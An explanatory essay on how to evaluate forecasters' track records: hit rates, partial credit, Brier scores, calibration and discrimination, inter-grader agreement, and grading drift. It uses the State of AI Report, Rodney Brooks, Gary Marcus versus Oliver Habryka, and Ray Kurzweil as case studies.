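# How to read a forecaster's track record when the grades change from year to year

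## What a forecast scorecard measures

A forecast scorecard is a list of past predictions with a verdict on each. Many forecasters publish one every year, and they often grade their own predictions. Suppose a forecaster makes ten predictions and five come true, then makes ten more of the same kind and only two come true. The score has fallen from 50% to 20%, but the forecaster hasn't necessarily got worse.

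The State of AI Report, an annual review of the AI field, had exactly those scores for its predictions of 2024 and 2025. Its forecasters may have become less skilled, but a harsher grader, bad luck or harder questions could also have caused the drop, and the percentage alone doesn't show which. To tell these causes apart, a reader first needs to know what the score measures.

### What makes a prediction gradable

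The State of AI Report's rule is that a prediction needs "a named event, a threshold, a deadline". In 2021, for example, it predicted that ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines, would be worth $500 billion within a year. The following October the company was worth about $165 billion, so the prediction was clearly wrong.

Other entries on the same list are much vaguer. The full scorecard, in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), includes a 2018 prediction that deep learning would keep dominating the discussion "without major alternatives appearing". It set no threshold, and the graders called it a partial hit, remarking that it was "not entirely clear how to evaluate this". One prediction still open for 2027 reads, in full, "AGI 2027." People define AGI (artificial general intelligence) in very different ways, so whoever grades that entry will have to choose a definition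 first.

Resolution criteria are the written conditions that decide whether a prediction came true. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, likens them to a legal contract, in that two people who read them carefully should expect the same verdict in the same circumstances. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* ask question writers to define their terms, deal with edge cases in advance, and name a data source and a fallback in case it stops publishing. They also recommend a test that they credit to Philip Tetlock, who studies political forecasting. A question passes if a genuine clairvoyant could look into the future and say definitively whether the conditions held. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails because she would have to ask what "decline" means, but she could look up whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's annual GDP rankings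 before 2050.

A prediction can specify an event, a threshold and a deadline and still be hard to grade. *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a 2016 bet between Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of cultured animal product for less than $100. Near the end of 2021 it was still unclear how often "regularly" meant, or what counted as a restaurant, and an arbiter had to settle the dispute. On Metaculus, administrators can declare a question ambiguous, or annul it if one of its assumptions no longer holds, and then nobody gets a score for it. The State of AI Report has no such category, so each graded prediction ends up as a hit, a partial or a miss.

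### Hit rates and partial credit

The usual score for plain yes-or-no predictions is the hit rate. The strict hit rate is the share of predictions the grader marked as full hits, and the lenient hit rate also includes partial hits. The half-credit score counts each partial hit as half a hit, so it falls between the two.

The State of AI Report grades a prediction as partial when it had the right direction but failed a specific condition, such as the size of the event or the company behind it. In 2019 the report predicted that a Google breakthrough in quantum computing would lead to at least five new startups in quantum machine learning. The breakthrough came, but the graders counted only about four startups, so they graded the prediction as partial.

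The answer to the opening puzzle depends heavily on how much a partial is worth. The first year had five hits, two partials and three misses out of ten predictions. The second had two hits, five partials and three misses.

| Measure | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Strict hit rate | 50% | 20% |
| Half-credit score | 60% | 45% |
| Lenient hit rate | 70% | 70% |

So the fall is thirty points, fifteen points or nothing at all. The number of outright misses did not change.

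A hit rate is also hard to interpret because no value is good or bad in itself. Someone who names ten long shots, each with a 20% chance, and sees two of them happen has got the number those odds predict. Someone else could reach 90% by predicting that nothing unusual will occur. The State of AI Report makes this point in its own defence, since most of its predictions concern events that rarely happen in any given year. Whether that defence is fair depends on how likely the events were, which a yes-or-no prediction doesn't state.

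### Scoring probabilities

A forecaster can attach a probability to each prediction. A single forecast of 80% is neither right nor wrong by itself, but a large group of them can be checked, because about 80% of those events should happen. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur.

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, compared 85 rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau with what happened. When the forecasters gave rain less than a 20% chance, it rained 7% of the time, which is about right. When they gave it 80% or more, it rained only half the time. Those high forecasts were badly overconfident, but rain was still more likely when the forecasters gave it a higher chance.

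The same paper introduced what is now the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Take four forecasts:

| Stated probability | Did it happen? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Yes | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
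| 70% | Yes | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 |
| 60% | No | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |
| 20% | No | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.50, and dividing by four gives a Brier score of 0.125. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, whatever happened. If we read every forecast above 50% as a "yes", the hit rate is three out of four. If the forecaster had said 99% instead of 60% on the one that failed, the hit rate would be the same, but the Brier score would be about 0.28, worse than always saying 50%.

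People report the Brier score on different scales. Brier's original version adds the squared gap for "rain" to the squared gap for "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern figure. On that scale the four forecasts above score 0.25, which a reader used to the modern scale would mistake for the score of a forecaster who knew nothing. Other writers put a minus sign in front of the score so that higher is better.

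### Two calibrated forecasters

A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. *Calibeating* (2022) compares two rain forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry day, while the other says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, since it rains on half of the days that get a 50% forecast, but only the first helps someone decide whether to take an umbrella. The first has a Brier score of 0, and the second has a score of 0.25.

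The 50% forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) calls this "resolution", as statisticians often do. The term can be confusing here because forecasters also use it for the settling of a question.

Two forecasters, Anna and Ben, give probabilities for the same ten events, five of which happen. Anna says 80% for five of the events, and four of those happen. She says 20% for the other five, and one of those happens. Ben says 50% for all ten. Both are perfectly calibrated, but Anna's Brier score is 0.16 and Ben's is 0.25. The whole gap comes from discrimination.

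The arithmetic behind this is quite general. When a forecaster uses a limited set of probabilities, we can group the forecasts by stated probability and split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared distance between the probability stated for each group and the share of events in that group that happened. Discrimination is the average squared distance between each group's share and f, the share of all events that happened. Base uncertainty is f(1 − f). For Anna, the sum is 0 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.16.

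In *The Brier score and its decomposition*, Kolassa works through a messier set of 64 forecasts, of which 30 came true. The Brier score is 0.199. Base uncertainty contributes 0.249, calibration error adds 0.012, and discrimination subtracts 0.061. Base uncertainty depends entirely on the events, which means that a large part of a score can have little to do with the forecaster.

### Why honesty pays

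The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters can expect their best score when they state the probability they really believe (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*). Lower scores are better. Someone who thinks an event has a 70% chance expects a score of 0.21 if she says 70% and 0.30 if she says 100%, because she would then score a full point in the 30% of cases in which she is wrong.

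Squaring the error is essential because without it a forecaster could improve her expected score by exaggerating. If she believed an event had a 70% chance and was scored on the plain distance between forecast and outcome, she would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% but only 0.30 for saying 100%. Brier had this kind of problem in mind in 1950 when he complained that forecasters found it easier to study how different forecasts would affect their score than to study the weather. Hit rates don't prevent this, since a forecaster can raise hers next year by picking safer predictions.

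The Brier score rewards honest forecasts on the questions asked, but it doesn't account for who chose those questions.

### Four reasons a yearly score moves

Four things can change a score from one year to the next: the strictness of the grader, luck, the difficulty of the questions and the forecaster's skill. It makes sense to check them in that order.

The grader is the first thing to check, because every later calculation uses the grader's verdicts. If a more generous grader had turned three of the second year's five partials into hits, the forecaster in the puzzle would have scored 50% in both years. A reader can check for this by regrading the near misses from both years by one standard, then asking a second person who has not seen the original verdicts to grade the predictions independently. The State of AI Report says that readers should treat its partials "with appropriate suspicion",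 and it publishes a reason for each verdict so that they can disagree.

Luck is the part of a score that depends on how chance events happened to turn out, and it averages out slowly. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) compares an imaginary forecaster who knows the true chance of every event with one whose probabilities are always ten percentage points off. On questions that are close to even, the error adds an average of only 0.01 to the Brier score. The worse forecaster has about a 16% chance of scoring better over 100 questions, and about a 2% chance over 400. An annual list of ten questions is far shorter than either. A reader can check for luck by calculating how often a forecaster whose ability had not changed would show a swing as large as the one on the scorecard.

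A forecaster's score also depends on the questions. In a town where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who always states the local average chance of rain gets a Brier score of 0.25. In a town where it rains one day in ten, the same method gets a better score, 0.09, without any more knowledge of the weather. Gneiting and Raftery therefore treat scores as comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations. MacKay goes further and says there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments with different events.

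Differences in question difficulty can also complicate research. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) examined more than 1,500 intelligence forecasts and found high calibration and discrimination. In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) welcomed the study but worried about "apple-orange comparisons" between these analysts and the experts in earlier work, who had done worse. A reader can check for changes in difficulty by scoring a comparator, such as a simple rule, a crowd or another forecaster, on the same questions. If the comparator's score fell by as much as the forecaster's, the questions probably got harder.

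Skill is the part of a forecaster's advantage that would recur on new questions of the same kind. It comes last because we can't observe it directly and can only estimate it from what the other three leave unexplained. The check is to estimate how reliable the record is, meaning how much of the difference between forecasters' scores reflects skill. The less reliable the record, the further we move the forecaster's score toward the group average. (Some accounts of the Brier score use "reliability" to mean calibration error.) MacKay applied this sort of caution to his own win in his mathematics department's prediction tournament for the 2010 football World Cup. He won by 0.002 over 64 matches, but his rule of thumb is that a winner needs a lead of more than 0.02 before we can be nearly certain that he is also the best forecaster. He concluded that he had probably got lucky.

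## Did the grading standard stay the same?

Grading drift is a change over time in how strictly a grader treats the same kind of near miss, and the grader may not notice it. The State of AI Report is a good record to check for drift because it grades 69 of its own predictions, from eight yearly lists, and gives a reason for every verdict.

### Where the score fell

The counts below come from the State of AI Report, which grades its own predictions in the following report. Each year below is the year of the predictions.

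| List | Graded | Hits | Partials | Misses | Strict hit rate | Lenient hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 38% | 50% |
| 2019 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| 2020 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 63% | 75% |
| 2021 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 2022 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 56% | 67% |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 70% |
| 2024 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 70% |
| 2025 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 70% |
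| All | 69 | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 67% |

The 2023 and 2024 lists had the same counts before the drop in 2025. Misses stayed at three, so the drop was entirely in how many predictions were graded as hits rather than partials.

The 2025 list had five partials, and no earlier list had more than two. From 2018 to 2024, the authors gave full or partial credit to 39 predictions and called 31 of them hits (79%). On the 2025 list, they gave credit to seven and called two of them hits (29%). A stricter grader would produce this pattern, but so would a year in which more predictions came close without quite coming true. We have to look at individual verdicts to tell which happened.

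The counts are the safest basis for comparison because the headline percentages aren't all comparable. Before the 2025 list was due for grading, the State of AI Report's scorecard put the overall record at 66% "with partial credit" by counting each partial as a full hit, while its accuracy page gave 59% by counting each as half. Both used the same 31 hits, 8 partials and 20 misses. Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025) scored the 2024 list "5/10", leaving partials out.

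### How to regrade a record blind

Regrading the near misses by one standard works best if the grader doesn't know which year each one came from. This takes five steps:

1. Find each prediction's original wording and date, in the document that first published it.
2. Write down what would have counted as success before looking at the verdict.
3. Gather the near misses from all years, hide the years and verdicts, and shuffle them.
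4. Grade them all by the same rule.
5. Put the years back and recalculate each year's score.

The date determines how long a prediction had to come true. *State of AI Report* dates its 2019 edition to June of that year and the next to October 2020, so the 2019 predictions had fifteen months before grading, when most lists had about twelve. The 2019 list also has the best hit rate in the table. With only six predictions, that could easily be a coincidence, but a regrader using a one-year limit should ignore anything that happened in the extra three months.

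Writing down the conditions before checking the outcome protects against hindsight. Once we know that a song reached number 27 in a chart, we may be tempted to decide that the forecaster only meant "a popular song".

A near miss here is any prediction that came close but failed at least one of its written conditions, whatever grade it received. A reader who looked only at predictions graded "partial" would find no drift, because a lenient grader marks near misses as hits.

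The blinding will never be perfect, because anyone who follows AI can date a prediction from the models it mentions. It helps if someone else prepares the list and removes the model names. The grader can still grade from an entry such as "A model scored 89.53% when the record was 90.88%."

Using the same rule for every year matters more than which rule is used. A strict rule might count a forecast as a hit only if every written condition held by the deadline, while a lenient one might require only that the main event happened roughly as described. It helps to grade every year under both rules, because if one year scores badly under both, a change of grading standard is unlikely to be the reason.

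### The near misses compared

In the *State of AI Report*, Benaich and Hogarth (2022) graded the 2021 list, Benaich (2023) graded the 2022 list, and Benaich and Chalmers (2024) graded the 2023 list. These are some of their closest calls, along with one from the 2025 list.

| List | What the prediction required | What the graders reported | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | A small image-recognition model matches the 90.88% record with a tenth of the parameters | 89.53%, with about a fifth of the parameters | Hit |
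| 2021 | Agents trained by reinforcement learning use transformers to beat humans at large, rich games | Progress by a model trained without reinforcement learning, and another that solves tasks in Atari games | Hit |
| 2022 | A leading language model trains on ten times as much data as an earlier model, Chinchilla | GPT-4 reportedly used about nine times as much | Hit |
| 2022 | Audio-generating tools attract over 100,000 developers | Two companies each claimed over a million users | Hit |
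| 2022 | Nvidia announces a strategic relationship with a company working on AGI | Nvidia invested in several | Partial |
| 2023 | An AI-generated song enters the US top ten or Spotify's Top Hits 2024 | One song reached number 27 in Germany, and another had supposedly done it the year before | Hit |
| 2023 | A large AI company acquires a maker of chips for running AI models | Large companies were building their own chips | Hit |
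| 2023 | At least one major AI company lists on the stock market | The chip company Cerebras had filed to do so | Partial |
| 2025 | Opposition to data centres affects the results of the 2026 US elections | The main elections were still a month away | Partial |

The image-recognition verdict was especially generous. Benaich and Hogarth counted the prediction as a hit because MaxViT, a Google model, "almost matched" the record, but MaxViT failed both numerical tests. It fell 1.35 percentage points short of the record. It was also only about five times smaller than the record holder, with 475 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) against 2.44 billion, while the prediction said ten times smaller.

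The evidence for the song prediction was also weak. The German result was in the wrong chart and well outside the top ten. Benaich and Chalmers also cited "Heart on My Sleeve", which they said had already achieved the predicted success the year before, but they gave no chart position for it. If that song succeeded before they made the prediction, it couldn't count, because the prediction covered the following twelve months.

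Air Street Capital's *State of AI Report* marked the data-centre prediction as partial because it also required an effect on the 2026 election results. The new edition is dated October 8, before the November midterms, so there were no results to check. This prediction lost its full hit over one unmet condition, while the predictions about the song and the image-recognition model kept theirs, so the standard looks stricter here.

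Some of the other verdicts don't fit that explanation. The graders were already strict with the 2019 list, where about four new quantum startups instead of five earned only a partial. They were strict about Nvidia too, since investing in several AGI companies is arguably more than the prediction asked for. The data-centre case also has a fairly close match in the 2023 list, which predicted that authorities would investigate a generative AI media company over misuse in the 2024 US election. Benaich and Chalmers graded that prediction a month before the vote, wrote "Not yet, but there's still time", and marked it as partial. Both predictions were waiting for an election when they were graded, two years apart, and both got a partial.

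Some grades are also inconsistent within a single year, which isn't drift. Benaich and Chalmers marked a prediction that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model as a miss, writing "Not quite yet - let's give it another year". That is hard to reconcile with the partial they gave the election prediction on the same slide. Naming the wrong company is also supposed to earn a partial, but they list their 2024 prediction about Apple's on-device AI as a miss, even though they describe it as the right trend with the wrong protagonist.

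Applying the strict rule to three of the lists gives a rough idea of how much the standard matters. The image-recognition and game-playing predictions on the 2021 list would no longer count as hits, and neither would the predictions about the song and the chip company on the 2023 list.

| List | Hits as published | Hits under the strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4 of 8 (50%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| 2023 | 5 of 10 (50%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
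| 2025 | 2 of 10 (20%) | At most 2 of 10 (20%) |

Regrading can't raise the 2025 figure, because a prediction graded partial has by definition failed a condition. If both 2025 hits remain hits, the drop from 2023 to 2025 shrinks from thirty points to ten. The earlier verdicts were visible during the regrading, so it shows only that the size of the drop depends heavily on a few close calls.

Metaculus' *How many State of AI Report 2021 predictions will be judged true* (2021) attracted 30 outside forecasters. The report's authors would do the judging, so a good forecast required a view of how generous they would be. They judged four predictions true, where a strict grader might have judged only two true.

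### Changes to wording and deadlines

The wording of the chip prediction also changed. In October 2023 Benaich predicted that a large AI company "acquires an inference-focused AI chip company". (Inference means running a model that has already been trained.) A year later Benaich and Chalmers printed the prediction as "acquires or builds" and marked it as a hit. They cited reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was raising money for this purpose, and noted that Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft "continue to build" their own AI chips. Adding "or builds" made the prediction much easier to fulfil, because those four companies were already building chips.

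The State of AI Report promises never to edit its original wording after publication. That is true of the 2023 slides, which still contain the original sentence. The report's scorecard includes a note that the 2024 slides broadened that sentence, but the prediction still counts as a hit in the 2023 total.

Benaich (2023) explains in *State of AI Report 2023* that keeping partial hits separate avoids "rounding a nearby event into a complete success". Benaich (2024) adds in *State of AI Report 2024* that the original thresholds should stay so that nobody can later replace a specific prediction with a broader one that is easier to satisfy. By Benaich's own standard, the song and the chip company shouldn't have been graded as full hits.

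Benaich and Hogarth have also relaxed deadlines. In 2022 they reopened six older predictions under the heading "better late than never" and marked five "Yes" and one "Sort of". One of the five predicted that Chinese and European defence startups would raise over $100 million between them in the twelve months from October 2020. The evidence was a $100 million investment in the German company Helsing in 2022, after the deadline.

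The authors did this openly, but late events have affected the official record inconsistently. A 2018 prediction about Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies and the US-China trade war earned a "Yes" in the 2022 review, but the authors still discuss it as a miss. Their 2020 prediction that Nvidia wouldn't complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm counts as a hit, although the deal collapsed sixteen months later. There is a reasonable case for treating them differently, because the Arm prediction set no deadline. A regrader should still write down a rule for late events before starting.

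### How much the comparison can prove

Publishing reasons doesn't make the yearly totals comparable, but it is the authors' main defence, and a good one against any charge of concealment. The score of 89.53% and the number 27 in Germany both come from their own slides, and this check would be harder without them.

The close calls can't prove that the standard changed either, because no two are identical. There is no common scale for comparing a miss of 1.35 percentage points on an image test with a miss of seventeen places in a music chart. A grader could also reasonably care more about an election result than about the exact size of a model.

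The forecasters may also have changed how they write predictions. A prediction with two conditions has more ways to come half true than a prediction with one. If the 2025 list had more two-condition predictions, it would have produced more partials even if the grading standard stayed the same. A reader can check this by counting the conditions in each prediction during the second step of the regrading.

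The change of authors may also have affected the grading. Ian Hogarth co-wrote the report until 2022, and Benaich has been its sole author since 2023, with help from a team. But the generous verdicts on the song and the chip company came after Hogarth left, so his departure can't explain everything. Two careful people can disagree about a near miss, which is a reason to have a second person repeat the grading.

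The evidence rules out a loss of accuracy as the whole explanation for the fall from five hits to two, but it isn't enough to estimate how much of the fall came from stricter grading.

### A list that stays fixed

On January 1, 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, and promised to review the same list every January until 2050. He predicted that each event would happen "by" a given year, "no earlier than" a given year, or "not in my lifetime", which means not before 2050. In his fourth review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022), he colours a date green if it was accurate, red if he was too pessimistic and blue if he was too optimistic.

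Brooks's eighth review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), keeps the original predictions, dates and comments unchanged and lists his updates in a separate column. This means he can't broaden a prediction, quietly drop an embarrassing one or choose easier questions next year. If the verdict on an entry changes, it must be because of either new events or a new standard.

This works very well when the prediction contains a number, because a number leaves little to argue about. Brooks said that electric cars would reach 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027. In the third quarter of 2025 they reached 10.5%, even with buyers hurrying to use a tax credit before it ended. Brooks now says he was far too optimistic about how quickly sales would grow.

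That example also shows a weakness of "no earlier than" predictions, which come true if the event never happens. Brooks had said that the first motorway lane reserved for driverless cars would arrive no earlier than 2021. In January 2021 he called this technically correct. A year later he changed the colour to blue, meaning "too optimistic", because nobody seemed to be working on such lanes, and he asked whether he deserved any credit. His rule for such cases didn't specify how many years must pass before a correct date turns blue. Although the change went against him, he was still grading the same prediction differently.

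Brooks has also become more generous to himself at least once. In 2018 he predicted that a "next big thing" would replace deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, as the hot topic in AI between 2023 and 2027. In 2022 he complained that all the candidates, including transformers, seemed to be derivatives of deep learning, and wrote that if nothing else arrived, he would probably have to give himself a bad grade. In 2026 he called the prediction correct because people had accepted large language models as the next big thing in 2023. Those models use transformers, and he explains in the same review that they are built on top of deep networks. The grade may be fair to what he predicted in 2018, but it is more generous than the one he said in 2022 he would probably give.

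The meanings of words can also change, even when the list of predictions stays the same. When Brooks wrote his predictions, "flying car" meant a vehicle that could drive on roads and fly. Companies now use the name for electric helicopters that carry passengers between landing sites. He expects "humanoid robot" to change in the same way and to cover machines with wheels for feet. One of five new predictions he made in 2025 is that robots' practical dexterity will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. That prediction will be hard to grade because he set no threshold for "pathetic".

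The hardest case so far is the word "driverless". Brooks predicted that a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points would reach a major US city no earlier than 2032. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He didn't accept that the prediction had failed, because remote staff help the cars when they get stuck. That year he introduced a category called "hemming and hawing", for achievements that look like the real thing but rely on human help that the companies don't disclose.

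Brooks has a reasonable case. In January 2019, before Waymo removed the drivers from its taxis, he wrote that driverless meant no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". Waymo's cars clearly depend on people. When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, the cars sent so many requests for human confirmation that a backlog built up, and stopped cars blocked intersections.

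But the 2018 entry doesn't mention remote staff, and Brooks accepts that they give high-level instructions and don't steer in real time. It isn't obvious that this counts as operating a car remotely. Brooks is also grading his own prediction, which would fail without the strict definition.

A reader can grade the entry under both definitions. If "driverless" means nobody is in the car to drive it, Brooks was about eight years too pessimistic. If it means no human helps at all, the prediction is still open. His related prediction, that driverless taxis would reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities no earlier than 2028, depends much less on the definition. Waymo was in five cities at the start of 2026 and planned to add five more that year, so it would have to go from ten cities to 50 in 2027 to prove him wrong.

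## Would another grader reach the same verdicts?

A forecaster can apply the same standard every year and still be a generous grader. To check for this, we need a second person to grade the same list independently, using the same wording and evidence.

Forecasters who grade themselves are often too kind. In a 2022 review of futurists' records, the programmer Dan Luu mentions one who gave himself five out of ten, while most of the people discussing the list online gave him zero or one. But Steve Yegge, a software engineer, scored his own old predictions lower than Luu did, so we can't correct for self-grading by subtracting a fixed amount.

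### Measuring agreement

Suppose Clara and Eric grade the same ten predictions.

| | Eric: hit | Eric: miss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara: hit | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Clara: miss | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Clara and Eric agree on eight out of ten, but they would agree on some by chance. If Clara assigned her seven hits at random and Eric did the same with his five, both would say "hit" 35% of the time (0.7 × 0.5) and both would say "miss" 15% of the time (0.3 × 0.5), so they would agree on half the list on average.

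Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For Clara and Eric, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

The correction matters most when nearly every prediction gets the same verdict. Suppose Clara and Eric grade an easy list, and each finds nine hits and one miss, but they disagree about which prediction missed. They again agree on eight out of ten, and both report a score of 90%. But chance agreement is now 0.82, so kappa is about −0.11.

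With only ten predictions, kappa is a rough guide. If Eric had accepted one more of Clara's hits, kappa would have risen from 0.60 to 0.78. Kappa also doesn't show which grader is more generous, so it's best to report the forecaster's score as a range. On the first list, the forecaster scored between 50% and 70%, depending on the grader.

The graders should then check whether each disagreement is about what happened or about what the prediction meant. They can usually settle what happened by looking it up. If they disagree about the meaning, more evidence may not help, and the fairest solution is to give the verdict under each reading.

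### Seven out of seven, or 3.25

In March 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of large language models, posted seven short predictions about AI for that year. In his review of the year he wrote that all seven were "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat about one late announcement. He later asked Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, for a critique. Habryka scored each prediction from 0 to 1, for a total of 3.25 out of 7.

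| Prediction for 2024 | Habryka's score | Points below Marcus |
|---|---|---|
| 7–10 models at the level of GPT-4 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing GPT-5) | 0 | 1 |
| Price wars | 1 | 0 |
| Very little moat (lasting advantage over rivals) for anyone | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| No robust solution to hallucinations (false statements made by AI models) | 1 | 0 |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 | 1 |
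| Modest profits, split 7–10 ways | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Total | 3.25 | 3.75 |

Kappa isn't useful here because Marcus called all seven predictions hits. If we round Habryka's scores, he found three hits, so the two men agree on three of the seven, which is exactly the agreement that chance would produce. Kappa would be zero for any mix of verdicts from Habryka, so we have to look at the individual predictions.

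Habryka inverted each prediction and asked whether the original or its opposite looked more correct in hindsight. This test is useful for vague predictions because the grader has to describe what failure would have looked like, and if nobody can, the prediction had little content.

However, the grader still has to choose the opposite. For "modest lasting corporate adoption", Habryka chose adoption that was either very close to zero or among the fastest of any technology in US history, so even fairly rapid adoption would have counted as "modest". This choice favoured Marcus, but Habryka thought AI adoption was so fast that the prediction failed anyway.

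To check the prediction about the number of models, Habryka used a list by the research group Epoch AI of models trained with about as much computing power as GPT-4. He counted more than twenty from 2024, well above the predicted range. His list included three of OpenAI's "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. These arguably don't belong in the count, because he regarded them as a big advance on GPT-4, but leaving them out still gives 17.

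Marcus accepted that his range was too low, but replied that only about two such models existed when he made the prediction and that people were surprised he expected so many. One commenter pointed out that people in Habryka's circle had been expecting dozens since mid-2023, so the two men disagreed about how bold the forecast was. Marcus would have been right if he had written "at least seven", but he included an upper limit. The models Habryka named came from eleven companies, so the prediction narrowly fails even if we count companies instead of models.

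**No massive advance.** OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 in 2024, but it did release its first reasoning models. In December it announced a much stronger one, o3, which is why Marcus added an asterisk. Habryka saw these models as a massive advance and gave the prediction zero. Marcus called this the most annoying verdict, because he had explicitly named GPT-5 as the yardstick when "practically everybody" thought it was imminent.

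Part of this dispute is factual. Habryka doubted that anyone in late 2023 had expected GPT-5 within a few months, so a commenter looked up old prediction markets. In January 2024, one market gave a 76% chance that GPT-5 would arrive before 2025, and the median expected date was September. So Marcus was right that he had gone against the general expectation for 2024, although "practically everybody" was an exaggeration. This affects how impressive his prediction was, not whether it came true.

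Marcus was right if the words in brackets defined "massive advance", but if they only gave an example, another kind of breakthrough could prove him wrong. One commenter noted that under the first reading the verdict depends on OpenAI's branding, since the company could have called a reasoning model GPT-5, and thought that half credit would also be reasonable. Another took Marcus's side on almost every item and said that progress from making models bigger seemed to have slowed after GPT-4. A third doubted that reasoning models were much of an advance.

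**Corporate adoption.** Habryka's evidence was that companies everywhere were trying to put AI into their products. Marcus answered that trying something out isn't adoption, and several commenters agreed. Another commenter cited surveys in which business use grew by more than 70% a year. That doesn't settle the question either, because use can grow quickly from a low base and still be modest.

The phrase is also ambiguous. Habryka took it to mean that adoption would be modest and lasting, but he accepted that Marcus might have meant that only a modest amount of adoption would last. Nobody could check the second reading at the end of 2024, because a year isn't long enough to show how much adoption will last.

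**Profits.** Habryka counted Nvidia, which was making enormous profits from AI chips. Marcus had left hardware companies out, and accused Habryka of inventing his own definition. At least one commenter thought Marcus clearly hadn't meant the chip makers. But even on Marcus's definition, it's hard to see how seven to ten companies could have split the profits, because he wrote in his own review that most of the companies involved had lost money.

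Most of the 3.75-point gap therefore comes from wording. Marcus and Habryka broadly agree on how many models came out, that GPT-5 wasn't among them, and that Nvidia did well. Corporate adoption is the main exception, and better surveys could narrow that disagreement. Marcus attributed the gap to bias and called the critique "incredibly uncharitable". Habryka may have been uncharitable in places, but he said that a score of four out of seven would be defensible and that five wouldn't be completely crazy.

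A fair summary is that Marcus got between 3.25 and 7 out of 7, or 46% to 100%. That range is too wide to be much use for comparing him with anyone else. One commenter suggested he could have narrowed it by predicting that no system released in 2024 would improve on GPT-4 through larger-scale training as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. That prediction would have been fairly clearly correct, but the commenter thought it would also have been uncontroversial.

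### Kurzweil's 86%

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil is famous for an accuracy rate of 86%, which comes from his own grading of 147 predictions. He published the grades in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), when most of the predictions had recently fallen due. He judged 115 correct and another 12 "essentially correct", or off by a year or two. His hit rate is 78% if only the first group counts and 86% if both do.

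Luu counted four correct predictions out of 59, or 7%. With some doubtful ones included, he counted seven out of 62. His 2022 analysis shows that he graded a list from Wikipedia, which Kurzweil's business partner Peter Diamandis had cited when he repeated the 86% claim. Many of the list's entries are predictions for 2019, which Kurzweil couldn't have graded in 2010. So Luu can't be right when he says in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026) that the 7% is the result for "the exact predictions" behind the 86%.

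A better comparison uses one book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, in which Kurzweil described the world of 2009. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he rated 89 of his 108 predictions from the book as entirely correct and 13 as essentially correct, or 94% in total. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), the researcher Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to grade the book's predictions for 2009. Nine people used a five-point scale from "true" to "false", and 42% of their verdicts were true or weakly true. In a separate group of volunteers, the figure was 30%.

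| Who graded | What they graded | True or partly true |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 108 predictions for 2009 | 94% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 statements for 2009 | 42% |
| The other volunteer group | 171 of those statements | 30% |
| Luu | 59 predictions for 1985–2019 | 7% |

A strict deadline can't explain the gap between Kurzweil's verdicts and the volunteers', because Armstrong's instructions, included in *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details* (2013), allowed two extra years for everything to come true. But he also told the volunteers not to give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt when a statement was ambiguous. Many statements were ambiguous because they used words such as "most" and "routinely". One reader of the results suspected that Kurzweil called a technology "common" if people could buy it at all. Another suggested that Kurzweil thought new technologies were more widespread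 than they were, while the volunteers knew too little about them. We could test that by showing the volunteers his evidence to see whether their verdicts changed.

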